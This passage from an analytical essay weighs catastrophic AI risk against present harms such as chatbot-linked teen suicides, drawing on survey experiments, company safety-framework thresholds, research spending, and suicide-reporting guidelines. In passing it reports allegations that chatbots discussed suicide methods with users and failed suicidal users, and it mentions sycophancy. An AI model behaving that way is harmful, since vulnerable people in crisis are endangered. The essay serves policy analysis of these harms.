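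The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

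This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people less able to worry about another. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it in arguing that such worries usually reinforce each other. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines. They did not report whether stories about present harms reduce concern about catastrophe, or ask about chatbot deaths. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas editors have to choose what goes on the front page and companies have to choose what their engineers work on.

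A new story seems to take news space from other issues without making people worry less about them. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when other news was competing for attention. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one at other times to have the same chance of relief. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, but worry about it did not.

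Legislatures are somewhere in between, because they have limited time but can pass more than one law. Within about two weeks in autumn 2025, California enacted both SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots, and a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is only one state, but it is evidence against a simple version of Leicht's fear.

Leicht also thinks the deaths have created a rare opportunity for broader rules, and mainly fears that politicians will waste it. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* is more hopeful, arguing that if companies had to test chatbots before children used them, they could use similar methods to look for larger dangers. In the same article, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says he worries about a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues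 that campaigns about everyday concerns, including mental health, can create public demand for measures against AI risks more generally.

Price answers *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This principle supports taking catastrophic risks seriously without justifying neglect of the deaths, and Price recommends working on both. Hyperdimensional likewise told a reader that the two kinds of research need not compete. Knowing how to keep a model's safeguards working over hundreds of messages, for instance, could help both when a user is suicidal and when a user is seeking a weapon.

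### What companies' safety frameworks count as severe

Large AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers that could stop them from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says this threshold is high so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

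OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has a lower threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no number of deaths in its definitions of dangerous capabilities. Both include manipulation, but not of the kind alleged in the lawsuits:

| Framework | Harm that counts | How it treats manipulation |
|---|---|---|
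| OpenAI, Preparedness | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Not a tracked category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Influence campaigns, election interference and similar efforts |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm, with no number of deaths | Misuse that could reasonably cause large-scale harm |

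A single suicide falls below all these thresholds, and a large number of suicides might too. If ChatGPT contributed to 720 suicides a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate a 1 per cent rise, the total would pass 2,000 within three years. But no single incident would involve more than a few deaths, so the 50-death test would never apply. The Preparedness Framework does not require the deaths to occur in a single incident, but suicides that accumulate slowly fit none of its tracked categories.

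OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four days after Adam Raine died. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would handle manipulation through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and monitoring after release. The change mainly concerned political influence, and despite how the timing looks, there is no sign that it weakened ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal users.

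A company may still address a harm that falls below the line. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many less severe risks. It already tested models' replies about suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it expanded its standard tests for future releases to check for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania. The new tests use other language models to grade whether a model's replies break the company's rules.

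OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model that crosses a "High" threshold until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that its Astra model needed in September 2026 after crossing the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has promised that sycophancy can also block a release, but it has published no comparable threshold for how often a model may fail a suicidal user.

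OpenAI could add a threshold based on the expected number of deaths per year across all users, instead of the number in one incident. This wouldn't require lowering the thresholds for other risks. The estimate would be very uncertain, but so are estimates of how likely a model is to help someone start an epidemic.

The deaths seem to have changed how OpenAI's leaders talk about risk. When Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, he named models' effect on mental health alongside their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* (2025). By August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules, but the reason was hacking, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

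### Data on coverage, research and spending

News coverage of death is heavily skewed. In 2018 students led by Owen Shen compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Suicide, homicide and terrorism received more than two-thirds of the coverage of the causes they studied, but accounted for less than 3 per cent of the deaths. Most deaths from heart disease are not news, so newspapers have good reason not to cover them in proportion to their number.

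Nobody appears to have published a similar count for harms from AI. The study described earlier included only articles on psychiatric harm from chatbots, 71 in all, so it cannot show whether such stories displaced others. A useful count would sort several years of AI coverage into deaths, small harms to many users, catastrophic risks and benefits. Researchers could then check whether coverage of the last three shrank after the Raines sued in August 2025 or whether total coverage grew.

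Spending figures are just as incomplete. In 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman AI, and in 2025 it announced up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. These amounts suggest that deaths linked to chatbots had not come to dominate its research agenda, but they leave out the company's own staff and computing, which probably cost far more. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. There is no public figure for what OpenAI spends on protecting users in distress.

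The clearest evidence that priorities are skewed towards emergencies comes from how AI is tested. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* that most evaluations of AI and mental health had focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in what researchers knew about other conversations. This supports The Hemingway Report's complaint about slow harm, though OpenAI is now trying to fill the gap. More than 80 licensed experts helped build its new test, which also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

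New laws may be skewed towards sympathetic victims, since California's SB 1119 does little for adults. Children do need more protection, and legislators can restrict their choices more easily, but neither reason explains why the law should do so little for adults in a suicidal crisis.

### Imitation after media coverage

Coverage of suicide can lead to more suicides. In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect. Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were not celebrities before they died, but their photographs and stories have appeared around the world, and other teenagers may identify with them. No published study seems to have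 tested whether coverage of chatbot deaths leads to imitation.

The evidence is mixed on whether one mass shooting makes others more likely. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a mass killing raises the chance of another for about 13 days, while Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no such short-term effect in 2018.

In its guidelines, the World Health Organization asks journalists not to describe the method or location of a suicide, publish notes, use sensational headlines, or present suicide as the result of a single cause or as a solution to problems. It also asks them to include information on where to get help. There is some evidence that such guidelines work. Austrian journalists adopted guidelines in 1987, following dramatic coverage of one kind of suicide in Vienna. Within six months, suicides and attempts of that kind had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

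These rules are hard to follow in a story about a chatbot, because the chatbot is often accused of discussing a method, and plaintiffs have to argue that it was a cause. Techdirt is right that much of the coverage reduces a suicide to one explanation. Even careful writers repeat too much. Hyperdimensional opens with details of Adam's method from his parents' complaint that its argument does not need. A reporter can leave out ChatGPT's answers and still say that it answered questions about methods, and can report that a family blames the company without adopting the family's explanation.

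Such details also appear in legal complaints, which media guidelines do not cover. Lawyers have a reason to quote the most shocking messages, and anyone can then read them. Courts could seal the passages about methods and leave the rest public. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases did something similar when she excluded passages on weapons and explosives from the chats she ordered released.

Stories about people who survive a crisis may have the opposite effect. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that Austrian suicide rates fell slightly after articles about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. A newspaper could therefore report on someone who told a chatbot about a plan to die and then got help from a friend or doctor, an outcome that lawsuits leave out.
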